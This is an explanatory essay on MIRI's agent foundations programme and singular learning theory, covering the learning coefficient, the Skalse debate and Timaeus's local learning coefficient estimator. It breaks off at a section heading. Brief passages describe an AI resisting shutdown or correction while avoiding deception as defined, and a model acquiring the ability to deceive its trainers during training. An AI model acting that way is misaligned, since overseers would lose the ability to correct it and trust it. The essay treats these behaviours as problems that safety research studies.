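# Singular learning theory, Timaeus and the aims of agent foundations

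## What agent foundations asked, and where its researchers stood by 2023

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how models such as neural networks learn from data. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which different internal settings can produce the same behaviour. From 2023, the nonprofit Timaeus used SLT to study AI systems, with the aim of making AI safer. It brought mathematicians and physicists into the field and raised money for theoretical work. An older theoretical programme, agent foundations, had by then lost much of its support at the institute that started it. Agent foundations seeks a mathematical and philosophical theory of what agents are, how they reason and decide, and when people can trust them. Both programmes use mathematics in pursuit of safe AI, but it is not obvious that they address the same questions.

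### Alignment and some machine learning terms

The institute was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Alignment is the problem of building such systems. Many people now also use the word for present-day systems, to mean roughly making an AI do what its designers and users intend.

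Most present-day AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b; a large language model has billions or more. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Training usually uses gradient descent, in which the computer works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses, and nobody can tell what it is just by looking at the parameters. Interpretability research tries to work it out.

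Bayesian learning instead keeps every parameter setting and assigns each one a probability. The probabilities before any data arrive form the prior. Multiplying each setting's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that setting, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior. If the loss L(w) is the average negative log probability that setting w assigns to each example, then after n examples the posterior weight of w is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−nL(w)). As data accumulate, the weight of a setting with higher loss therefore shrinks exponentially relative to that of a setting with lower loss. Gradient descent, by contrast, ends at a single setting and never computes a posterior.

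### Six questions

MIRI released its research agenda in December 2014. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, and a July 2016 note records the agenda's new title, "Agent Foundations", which gave the field its name. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by two other MIRI researchers, Demski and Garrabrant, surveys much of the same material. Six questions recur in these works.

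1. Embedded agency: how can an agent reason and act well when it is a physical part of the world it is trying to change, and too small to hold a full model of that world?
2. Logical uncertainty: how should a reasoner assign probabilities to logical and mathematical facts that it has no time to work out?
3. Decision theory: what makes one action the best available, when the agent will in fact take only one and others may be copying or predicting it?
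4. Tiling, or trust between an agent and its successors: when can an agent rely on a later version of itself, or on a smarter machine that it builds, to keep pursuing the same goals?
5. Corrigibility: how could designers build an agent that lets them correct it or switch it off, and that has no incentive to deceive them?
6. Concepts and the world: if people state a goal in their own concepts, how can a machine find what those concepts refer to in its own, perhaps very different, model of the world?

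The agenda also covered value learning, the problem of getting a machine to learn what people want. Value learning depends heavily on question 6, since a machine has to locate people in its model before it can learn anything about what they want.

Embedded agency is the broadest of the six. Demski and Garrabrant explain it with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on, has no fixed channels for input and output, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. There is a good theory for agents like Alexei: AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI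 is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. People had long asserted such failures informally. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state them exactly and prove them, mainly for a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts.

Demski and Garrabrant place decision theory and trust in successors under the same heading. They also worry about subsystems, because a search through a rich enough space of solutions can find one that is itself an optimiser whose goals differ from those of the search.

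To illustrate logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with two exits and a complex ball-and-lever machine inside. Someone who knows every detail of the machine may still not know where the ball will come out, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the consequences of any hypothesis. MIRI made progress on this problem. In 2016 it promised news of a "major breakthrough", and soon published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time.

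Decision theory runs into trouble when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Neither copy can physically affect the other, so an agent using standard causal reasoning treats its opponent's move as fixed and defects. But the copies must make the same move, so they would do better if they cooperated. A satisfactory theory has to explain what would happen if a program did something it does not in fact do, and it has to cover opponents that match the agent only 98% of the time.

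Corrigibility also has a toy version, called the shutdown problem. The task is to find preferences that make an agent switch off when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that penalties for deception would be enough, since an agent could avoid deception as defined while still resisting. They had only one partial solution.

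In question 6's example, programmers rate a machine by how much diamond it makes, and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the machine's model of the world uses quantum physics, it is unclear which parts of the model count as atoms. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem ontology identification. Shallow Review's *Theory*, a catalogue of current research, lists a closely related topic called natural abstractions, a theory of how systems learn concepts and when one system's concepts translate into another's.

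### Tiling and Löb's theorem

Tiling best illustrates what an answer to one of these questions might look like, and how a precise obstacle can block it. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a formal system T, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, that the action is safe. The agent considers building a successor that is faster and cleverer but keeps the same system and the same rule.

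The agent cannot approve the successor by checking everything the successor will do, because if it could work all of that out in advance, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. So it needs a general argument, which would go roughly like this: the successor acts only when T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so whatever the successor does will be safe.

The middle step causes the difficulty, because the agent must prove that step too, using only T. For every action the successor might take, the agent needs T to prove □P → P, where P is the statement that this action is safe and □P means "T proves P". By Löb's theorem (1955), if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

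To see why, suppose T proves □P → P, and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove P. But T fails to prove P exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this strength can do that. So "not P" contradicts T, which means T proves P.

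If T proved □P → P for every statement P that says a possible action is safe, T would also prove that every possible action is safe, including the disastrous ones, and the safety rule would rule out nothing. If T proved it for every statement, T would prove that 0 = 1. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so the agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system. But that successor could approve only one with a still weaker system, so the proof system would get weaker with each round of self-improvement.

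Letting an agent trust its future self without reasons does not help much. Demski and Garrabrant note that such agents tend to be consistent but unreliable. An agent like this can put off a task forever, because at every moment it trusts its later self to do it.

Researchers have since found ways around parts of the obstacle. In 2018 Nate Soares reported a solution to the original version of the problem, which he had not then published. Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he had no positive result. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from his observation and sketches some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. Switching to probability solves less than it may seem to, because Soares and Fallenstein had already reported that many of the same difficulties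 carried over into early probabilistic logics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the tiling problem in 2013, and in 2025 the positive theory was still at the stage of sketches.

### Why the theory was supposed to come first

The tiling argument does not depend on how the agent works inside, so the agent could be a neural network or something not yet invented. Soares and Fallenstein wanted this generality, and looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would face, whether such systems were ten years away or a hundred. They used definitions, proofs and small toy models, and hardly any experiments. The closest thing to an experiment that they cite is a Haskell program in which agents read one another's source code and cooperate when they can prove enough about their opponents.

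Their case for doing this work before anyone built a superintelligence begins with the limits of testing. They cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, set to evolve an oscillator, turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that result. A system smarter than its designers would presumably find even stranger solutions, some of which could be catastrophic. So good behaviour in tests is not enough, and designers also need to know why the system should behave well elsewhere. To know that, they must state exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and explain why this particular system solves it. They can state the problem before the system exists, although the explanation has to wait until it does.

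Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers then knew what their practical shortcuts were approximating.

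The case for agent foundations depends heavily on whether ordinary AI research would produce this understanding anyway. The researchers granted that it might, since theory had often come before application, but noted that in many other cases application had come first. They argued that flawed methods of reasoning might be good enough to build a superintelligence but not to align one, so nobody would be forced to fix the theory in time. Someone who expects the important failures to appear early, in weaker systems that engineers can study and repair, has much less reason to accept this argument.

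MIRI aimed for "deconfusion" rather than blueprints. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, defined deconfusion as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Logical induction counted as progress by that standard, although Soares called it only a partial answer. The standard also makes progress hard for outsiders to judge. In a 2026 forum discussion, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter objected that many of the problems are either ill-defined or intractable. The commenter argued that proofs about arbitrary programs rarely succeed, and that decision theory involves finding the properties of logically impossible situations, which do not exist. A working mathematician in the thread agreed. Slow progress on tiling gives the objection some support, but logical induction is the best evidence against it.

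### How MIRI withdrew

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, but gave it a smaller share of its effort in stages after that. In 2016 MIRI decided to give about half its research time to a second agenda, on machine learning systems. MIRI (2017) announced further new directions, while continuing with agent foundations. The new directions involved a lot of engineering. Staff wrote software to test their ideas and looked for a transparent alternative to gradient descent, and by default they did not publish what they found.

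In December 2020 Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this newer project had "largely failed". He was referring to the directions begun in 2017, not to agent foundations. In the same post MIRI named two pieces of foundational theory as its most interesting public work of the year: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between agent and environment as something to derive, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment.

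Agent foundations did not gain when the other programme failed. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI described "smaller-scale support" for both programmes in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of that month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic that such work could yield significant results in the time available. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had set up a donation page. Demski and Garrabrant later joined a new team at Resolution, the nonprofit that Timaeus's leaders helped to found (Gillen, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*).

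MIRI's stated reason for the withdrawal was lack of time. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers forecast when human-level general AI would arrive, and the median forecast was nine years. MIRI's leaders thought alignment research, including their own, had moved far too slowly for that timeline. MIRI did not announce that the questions were mistaken, and money does not explain the withdrawal either. Its end-of-year update put its reserves at $16 million, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024), and it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019.

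A mathematically trained newcomer therefore had few groups to join in 2022. Anyone could work on the published problems, but MIRI's Agent Foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to expand it. The team had never been easy to join. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician, and that it had required a very close match in research taste. Outside MIRI, people doing mathematical work on alignment were scattered, mostly worked outside universities, and often did not publish. When applicants did not fit MIRI's own niches, it often sent them to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

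## What singular learning theory says about how models learn

Watanabe, his students and his collaborators built singular learning theory over about twenty years, without AI safety in mind. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, began looking at it around 2020 to see what it could explain about neural networks. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet said that, as far as he knew, only Watanabe's circle had really studied the learning process the theory describes.

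The theory bears on the old puzzle of why neural networks generalise, meaning that a network that does well on its training examples usually does well on new examples from the same source. This is surprising because large networks can fit almost anything. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, that large networks reach zero training error even when the correct labels are replaced with pure noise. Many parameter settings therefore fit the training data perfectly but disagree widely on other inputs. Classical bounds that count parameters cannot explain why training tends to find a setting that generalises.

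### Regular and singular models

A statistical model gives a probability distribution over possible data for each parameter setting. Most textbook theory assumes the model is regular, which means that different settings give different distributions and that a small move in any direction changes the distribution at a nonzero rate. (For the second condition to hold, the Fisher information matrix must not be zero in any direction.) Fitting a straight line to noisy points is regular, since any change to the slope or the intercept gives a different line. Near the best setting of a regular model, the loss looks like a bowl with one lowest point. As data accumulate, the posterior gathers around that point in an ever narrower bell curve.

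A model is singular if either condition fails. Suppose we model data with a bell curve centred at w³. Different values of w give different curves, but the centre's rate of change is zero at w = 0. Other singular models fail the one-to-one condition. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) lists mixture models, matrix factorisations and neural networks among them.

Neural networks belong on the list because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Doubling all the weights going into such a neuron and halving all the weights coming out doesn't change the network's behaviour. Neither does swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections.

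Symmetries like these make the network singular, but they exist at almost every parameter setting, so we learn little from them about any particular solution. Murfet called them "boring" when he spoke to Filan. If they were the only degeneracy, a statistician could more or less subtract the redundant parameters and carry on as before. The interesting degeneracy differs from one solution to another.

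Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generates the data and a network with four learns from it, so one neuron is spare. If the spare neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything, and vice versa. It can also copy one of the other neurons and share its output in any proportion. These families of solutions meet. Where the spare neuron's weights are all zero, either the incoming weights or the outgoing weight can change without affecting the network's output, but not both at once. A network that needed all four neurons would not have this freedom.

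### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory measures degeneracy by volume. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at setting w exceeds the lowest possible loss. Let V(ε) be the share of parameter space, weighted by the prior, where K(w) is at most ε. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A low λ means that the supply of nearly optimal settings shrinks slowly as the standard gets stricter. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT.

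Three small examples show how this works. In them, a model has two parameters, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and every setting is equally likely in advance. The possible settings form a square of area 4, and ε = 0.0001.

If the loss is x² + y², the nearly optimal settings form a disc of radius 0.01. Its area is about 0.000314, or 0.008% of the square. If the loss is x², y has no effect, so the nearly optimal settings form a strip 0.02 wide that runs the full height of the square and covers 1% of it. If the loss is x²y², the nearly optimal settings are those where xy lies between −0.01 and 0.01. They form a cross along the two axes, thickest near the centre. Integrating shows that the cross covers 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 5.6%, of the square.

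| Loss | Nearly optimal region | Share at ε = 0.0001 | Share at ε = 0.000001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | disc | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 | 1 |
| x² | strip | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| x²y² | cross | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 | 2 |

When ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100, the strip by 10 and the cross by only about 7. The cross shrinks least because its multiplicity of 2 adds a logarithmic factor.

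A very small network can have the loss x²y². Its single neuron multiplies the input by x and then by y, with no nonlinearity, and the correct output is always zero, so the squared error is proportional to x²y². The arms of the cross are the lines x = 0 and y = 0, and on either line the neuron always outputs zero.

Murfet told Filan that, in simple cases where the loss near a solution looks like a sum of D squares, λ is D/2. With ten parameters and a sum of eight squares, the loss doesn't change in two directions, and λ is 4. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, but in a singular model it can be much smaller and need not be a multiple of 1/2. For the bell curve centred at w³, with the true centre at zero, the loss is proportional to w⁶ and λ is 1/6.

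λ describes a rate and not a size. The loss 1000x² has a much thinner strip of good settings than x² does, but the same λ. Murfet therefore prefers to think in bits: λ measures how much more precisely one has to specify a setting, starting from a nearly correct one, to bring it a fixed factor closer to correct. Halving ε takes about λ extra bits.

For most losses, λ is harder to find than it is for these. Watanabe's method relies on a theorem in algebraic geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities. The theorem guarantees changes of coordinates after which the loss is, locally, a product of powers of the new coordinates times a factor that is never zero. If a coordinate has power k in the loss and power h in the volume factor that the change of coordinates introduces, it contributes the ratio (h + 1)/k, and λ is the smallest such ratio. The loss x²y² is already in this form. Both coordinates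 give (0 + 1)/2, so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. For x² + y², substituting x = u and y = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and introduces the volume factor |u|, so λ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

This calculation is hard for neural networks, and mathematicians have exact answers only for special families, such as deep networks without nonlinearities. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) derived upper bounds for a wider class with one hidden layer. The bounds show that extra neurons can add little to λ. For example, a network with one input, one output and ten more hidden neurons than it needs has twenty extra weights, which would add 10 to λ in a regular model. If the activation function is smooth, is not a polynomial and outputs zero for zero input, Kurumadani's bound implies that they add at most 2.

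### Free energy and phase transitions

After n examples, the posterior weight of a parameter w, before rescaling, is its prior weight times e^(−nL(w)). We can compare two kinds of solution by adding up this weight over the region of parameter space around each. A region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of its total, so a region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability.

To estimate it, let L now stand for the lowest loss in the region. A factor of e^(−nL) comes out of the sum, and what remains is the prior weight of each setting times e^(−nK(w)). That last factor is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n, and close to 0 where K(w) is much larger. So the sum is roughly the volume of settings with K(w) below 1/n, which is V(1/n), or about n^(−λ) times a power of log n. Taking minus the logarithm gives

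F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

Watanabe proved this formula. Its accuracy term, nL, grows in proportion to the amount of data, while its complexity penalty, λ log n, grows much more slowly. In a regular model, λ is d/2 and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models, which adds half of log n for each parameter. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes free energy in another way, as the total training loss averaged over the posterior plus a measure of how far the data have moved the posterior from the prior.

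The same λ determines how well a Bayesian learner generalises. The learner predicts by averaging over the whole posterior. If the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected error of its predictions on new data is about λ/n. So a model with a million parameters can generalise like a much smaller one if its λ is low enough.

The formula also implies that Bayesian learning can proceed in jumps. Suppose a network has a crude solution with loss 0.50 and λ = 5, and a finer solution with loss 0.49 and λ = 50. Using only the two leading terms and natural logarithms, the crude solution has a free energy of about 5,046 at 10,000 examples, and the finer one about 5,361. The crude solution therefore has about e^314 times as much posterior weight, despite its higher loss. At 100,000 examples the figures are about 50,058 and 49,576, and the finer solution has nearly all the weight. The two free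 energies are equal at about 48,600 examples, where 0.01n = 45 log n.

Near the crossover, the odds go from 100 to 1 against the finer solution to 100 to 1 in its favour within about a thousand examples, or 2% of the data. Researchers call this abrupt change a phase transition, like water freezing at a particular temperature. In a regular model, every solution with a bowl around it has the same λ, so the complexity terms cancel and the more accurate solution has no extra complexity penalty to overcome. If two solutions of a singular model are equally accurate, the one with lower λ gains weight as n grows.

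This transition is a change in a probability distribution as the amount of data increases. The derivation does not involve a network moving through parameter space during training.

### What Watanabe proved, and what remains open

Watanabe's theorems describe the posterior as the number of training examples goes to infinity. They require the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. They also require that the variation in how well a parameter setting predicts individual examples not be too large compared with its average error. Mathematicians accept the theorems, but there are doubts about applying them to real networks, which are trained by gradient descent on finite data.

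No theorem establishes that the regions where gradient descent tends to stop are those with high posterior probability, and Levine lists this missing link among the field's open problems. Even the definitions do not carry over easily. In deep networks without nonlinearities, where researchers can solve the training dynamics exactly for suitable starting points, the loss falls in steps, with long flat stretches near saddle points. A saddle has settings with lower loss right next to it, so the volume of nearby settings that do at least as well as the saddle does not shrink to zero, and the usual local version of λ is undefined there.

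Experts on the theory disagree about how much this matters. Murfet told Filan that the step from the posterior to training has no rigorous justification, and that he treats it as a prediction to test. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise states that tests on small models support the theory for Bayesian learning, but that its connection with stages in ordinary training is a conjecture.

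The other gap is that the leading-order formula leaves out some terms. If these remainders differed by 100 in favour of the crude solution in the example above, the crossover would move from 48,600 examples to about 59,500. The remainder includes the size of each region under the prior, and for a network with billions of parameters nobody knows in advance how large the differences are. Chance also affects the crossover, because the two losses fluctuate from one sample of data to the next.

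In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the theory is exact for large enough n, but argues that in the worst case "large enough" could be exponential in some power of the number of parameters. He adds that a small change to the model or the data almost always destroys exact singularities.

The cross illustrates his second point. Adding a tiny bowl to it makes the loss x²y² + 0.000001(x² + y²). This loss has a single best setting with a proper bowl around it, so λ is 1. But the bowl shapes the volume only when ε falls below about 10^(−12), which corresponds to a trillion examples. With less data, the nearly optimal region still shrinks as if λ were about 1/2. The formal λ would therefore mislead anyone working at a realistic scale, although a measurement at that scale could still be informative.

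Vaintrob also describes cases where he thinks the theory's predictions fail. One is a network that learns modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Mean field theory, a different approximation from physics, predicts this network's Bayesian behaviour well. In that approximation, the leading term of the free energy depends on how the weights are distributed across many neurons, and its coefficient is not a rational number, whereas λ must be rational. Another case is approximating a large matrix by a product of smaller ones. Singular learning theory needs a clear gap in size between the important components of the matrix and the negligible ones, but in real networks the sizes decrease gradually.

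However, Murfet has reported that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well in small toy models with fairly little data. He regards its validity at larger scales as an empirical question. That seems right, but it means that we can't rely on Watanabe's proofs to justify conclusions from experiments on real networks. Vaintrob admires many of those experiments, but he would describe them as applying ideas from thermodynamics to machine learning, and he doubts that they confirm singular learning theory in particular.

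### Does the theory explain why neural networks generalise?

The best-known criticism came from Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked on generalisation. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) starts by comparing a polynomial with 500,000 free coefficients, fitted to 50,000 data points, with a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The polynomial should be expected to predict poorly, but the network predicts well. Skalse argues that because the theory covers both models, something beyond it must account for the difference.

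In Skalse's view, the account is missing inductive bias, which is a learner's preference for some functions over others that also fit the data. In a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the prior and from the map that turns parameters into functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, including bad ones. Skalse calls their guarantee of good predictions "Bayesian sleight of hand" because the predictions are good by the standard of the learner's own implicit assumptions, which may not suit the world.

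He supports this with a model of fourth-degree polynomials that has fifteen parameters. The coefficient of x⁴ is one parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on up to the constant term, a product of five. Among the functions that pass through the point (1, 1), the constant function f(x) = 1 looks simplest. Skalse argues that the theory favours x⁴ instead, because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged.

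Skalse's example needs a small change to show this. Once there are enough data to tell the functions apart, each solution has to satisfy five conditions, one for each coefficient, and ten directions stay free. So λ is 5/2 for both x⁴ and the constant function. Their multiplicities differ, at 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the model favours x⁴, but only through the log log n term. If each product is replaced with a power of a single parameter, so that the coefficients are a, b², c³, d⁴ and e⁵, then λ is about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant function. So a model can satisfy every assumption of the theory and still favour functions that look needlessly complicated.

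Murfet replied in the comments on Skalse's post by separating two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data could generalise at all. He thinks the theory nearly settles this, apart from the gaps already described. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about, when other singular models do not. He said the theory is far from answering this, since very few of its results are about neural networks specifically. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. He also thought the first question was never very mysterious from a Bayesian point of view.

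Murfet did claim some progress on the harder question. For a learner that picks one setting at random from the posterior, the expected error is roughly the lowest achievable loss plus (λ + ν)/n. The singular fluctuation ν, a second quantity from Watanabe's theory, measures how much the posterior varies. One could therefore explain why networks generalise by explaining why the lowest achievable loss, λ and ν are all low on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction is not trivial, but thought that studying the map from parameters to functions would get closer to an answer.

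Others objected to particular steps. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions, and found it odd to complain that the theory ignores the last two. He is right about λ for any particular model, but Skalse's complaint still applies to the general theorems, which do not determine λ for a given network or whether the functions with low λ are the useful ones.

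Jesse Hoogland called the polynomial example pathological because its symmetries are nearly the same everywhere. Real networks also have local symmetries. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a line made of straight pieces, and if two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these hidden joints, so they should have lower λ. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks, but noted that it depends on how one writes functions in terms of parameters. The version with powers supports his caveat, since its extra freedom is also local, appearing only where a coefficient is zero.

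Another commenter tried to build an explanation from the spare-neuron example. If a small network generates the data, a larger network will have low-λ solutions that match it, so networks should learn simple data easily. The argument works if the world resembles the output of small neural networks. That assumption about the world is plausible, but no theorem about volumes can establish it.

Skalse also objected to taking n to infinity. He argued that classical learning theory already shows that well-behaved learners generalise with unlimited data, and that the mystery is why they do so with little data. Another commenter replied that the classical bounds are far too loose for real networks. Skalse agreed that classical theory is inadequate when data are scarce. Singular learning theory has the same gap. Its λ/n result is sharper than a worst-case bound, but nobody has proved how much data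 a large network needs before the result becomes accurate.

His last example concerns the claim that the posterior ends up concentrated at the most singular points. With the loss x²y², the central 1% of the square contains about 18% of the nearly optimal settings at ε = 0.0001 and 42% at ε = 0.000001, and the share slowly approaches 100% as ε shrinks. With the loss min(|x|, |y|), the same two axes are optimal, but the arms of the cross have constant width, and the centre contains about 10% however small ε gets. That loss has sharp creases, so it is not analytic and Watanabe's theorem does not cover it. ReLU networks also have creases. Skalse grants that smooth functions can approximate them, but the approximation may matter when n also goes to infinity.

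Some people object to the theory because networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian sampling. Skalse, though a critic of the theory, did not raise this objection, because he thinks gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. Murfet, one of the theory's leading advocates, thinks the two differ more than Skalse believes.

Skalse's main claim still holds. Watanabe's theorems show that a huge model need not generalise badly, but not why neural networks generalise well. Explaining that requires a further assumption, that low-λ solutions tend to be simple in a sense that suits real problems. Skalse and his critics mostly believe this about neural networks, but nobody in the exchange could derive it. Some of the dispute was about presentation. Liam Carroll, who had written a popular introduction called *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, suggested that Skalse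 was really criticising the theory's proponents, since Watanabe had never made such claims about deep learning. Murfet agreed that some readers had come to believe the theory had solved more than it had.

The theory has a further limit for safety, because λ does not measure whether a solution is the intended behaviour or a shortcut. Two solutions can agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere. If the shortcut has the lower λ, it gains posterior weight, and Levine notes that nothing in the theory guarantees that the favoured solution is the one the designers wanted. By the end of the exchange, Murfet said the theory's value lay in understanding phase transitions and how structure emerges, and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there.

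## How the theory was turned into a measurement of neural networks

The plan to use singular learning theory for AI safety dates from July 2023, just after the first conference to bring the theory's researchers together with people working on alignment. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed studying how structure forms inside a neural network while it trains. They hoped to add to mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers usually start from a trained network and try to work out which features of the input it represents and which groups of components, or circuits, do the computing. Developmental interpretability would follow the network from its random starting point and interpret each change as it happens. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains a body by tracing its growth from an embryo.

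### The 2023 proposal

The proposal assumes that much of a network's important structure appears in phase transitions, which are fairly sudden changes separated by longer periods of little change. If so, researchers can find the transitions, work out which weights each one changed, and interpret those changes in order, rather than interpret the whole network at every moment. The record of transitions would then help them describe the finished network.

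This matters for safety because a model might become able to deceive its trainers, or acquire an unintended value, in one of these transitions. Anyone who detected the transition would know when to test the model and which weights to inspect. In the best case, developers could prevent the change or stop the training run. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that the case was stronger than it had been presented. Behaviour changes slowly enough between transitions for people to see where it is heading, so the transitions are where extrapolation fails.

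The authors listed four ways the plan could fail. Transitions might account for only a small share of the structure, or they might be too frequent for anyone to pick out the important ones. Each might involve most of the network, so that researchers would have to reinterpret all of it every time. Or the structures might form in transitions but not be enough, taken together, to explain the complete model. The authors had evidence against the third possibility, since networks can perform very well even when training can adjust them only within a tiny subspace of their parameters. They had less evidence about the others, and planned six months of checks on known examples.

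They also had to connect the theory to practice, since Watanabe's phase transitions happen to a posterior and not to a training run. They conjectured that most of the sudden changes people had reported in training were nevertheless phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, because the shape of the loss governs both the posterior and training.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Testing any of this required a value of λ for an actual network. Watanabe's λ describes the best solutions in the whole parameter space, but a trained network has one particular parameter setting, w*. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined the local learning coefficient (LLC), a version of λ that counts only settings near w*.

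Measuring volumes directly is infeasible in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues' estimator instead makes random changes to the network's weights and measures how much worse the network performs.

1. Record the loss at the trained parameters w*, and start from there.
2. Pick a small random batch of data and move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.
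3. Pull the parameters slightly back towards w*, and add random noise to every one of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times, recording the loss each time. Discard the early records, from before the loss has settled at a steady level.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply the difference by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples.

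In symbols, if s is the step size and γ the strength of the pull, each move is

Δw = (s/2) · [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise of variance s

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss on the current batch and β = 1/log n. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. Each move costs about as much as an ordinary training step. Older samplers have to go through the entire dataset for every move, which is far too expensive for a large network.

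The gradient pushes the parameters towards low loss, and the noise scatters them. After enough moves, the sampler visits each nearby setting with a frequency proportional to e^(−nβL(w)), apart from the effect of the pull. This distribution is a flattened version of the posterior, with what physicists would call a higher temperature. In a highly degenerate network, the noise mostly moves the parameters in directions that do not affect the loss, so the average excess loss stays small.

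The factor n/log n comes from how volume grows. The volume of settings with excess loss below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so the amount of space at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler therefore draws settings with excess loss ε at a frequency proportional to ε^(λ−1) · e^(−nβε), and the average of ε under that weighting is λ/(nβ). Multiplying this average by nβ, which is n/log n, gives λ.

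Suppose that n is 1,000,000 and the sampled settings have an average loss 0.001 higher than the trained network's. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so n/log n is about 72,400. Multiplying that by 0.001 gives an estimated LLC of about 72. A regular model with the same coefficient would have about 145 parameters, however many the network has.

### How the sampler can mislead

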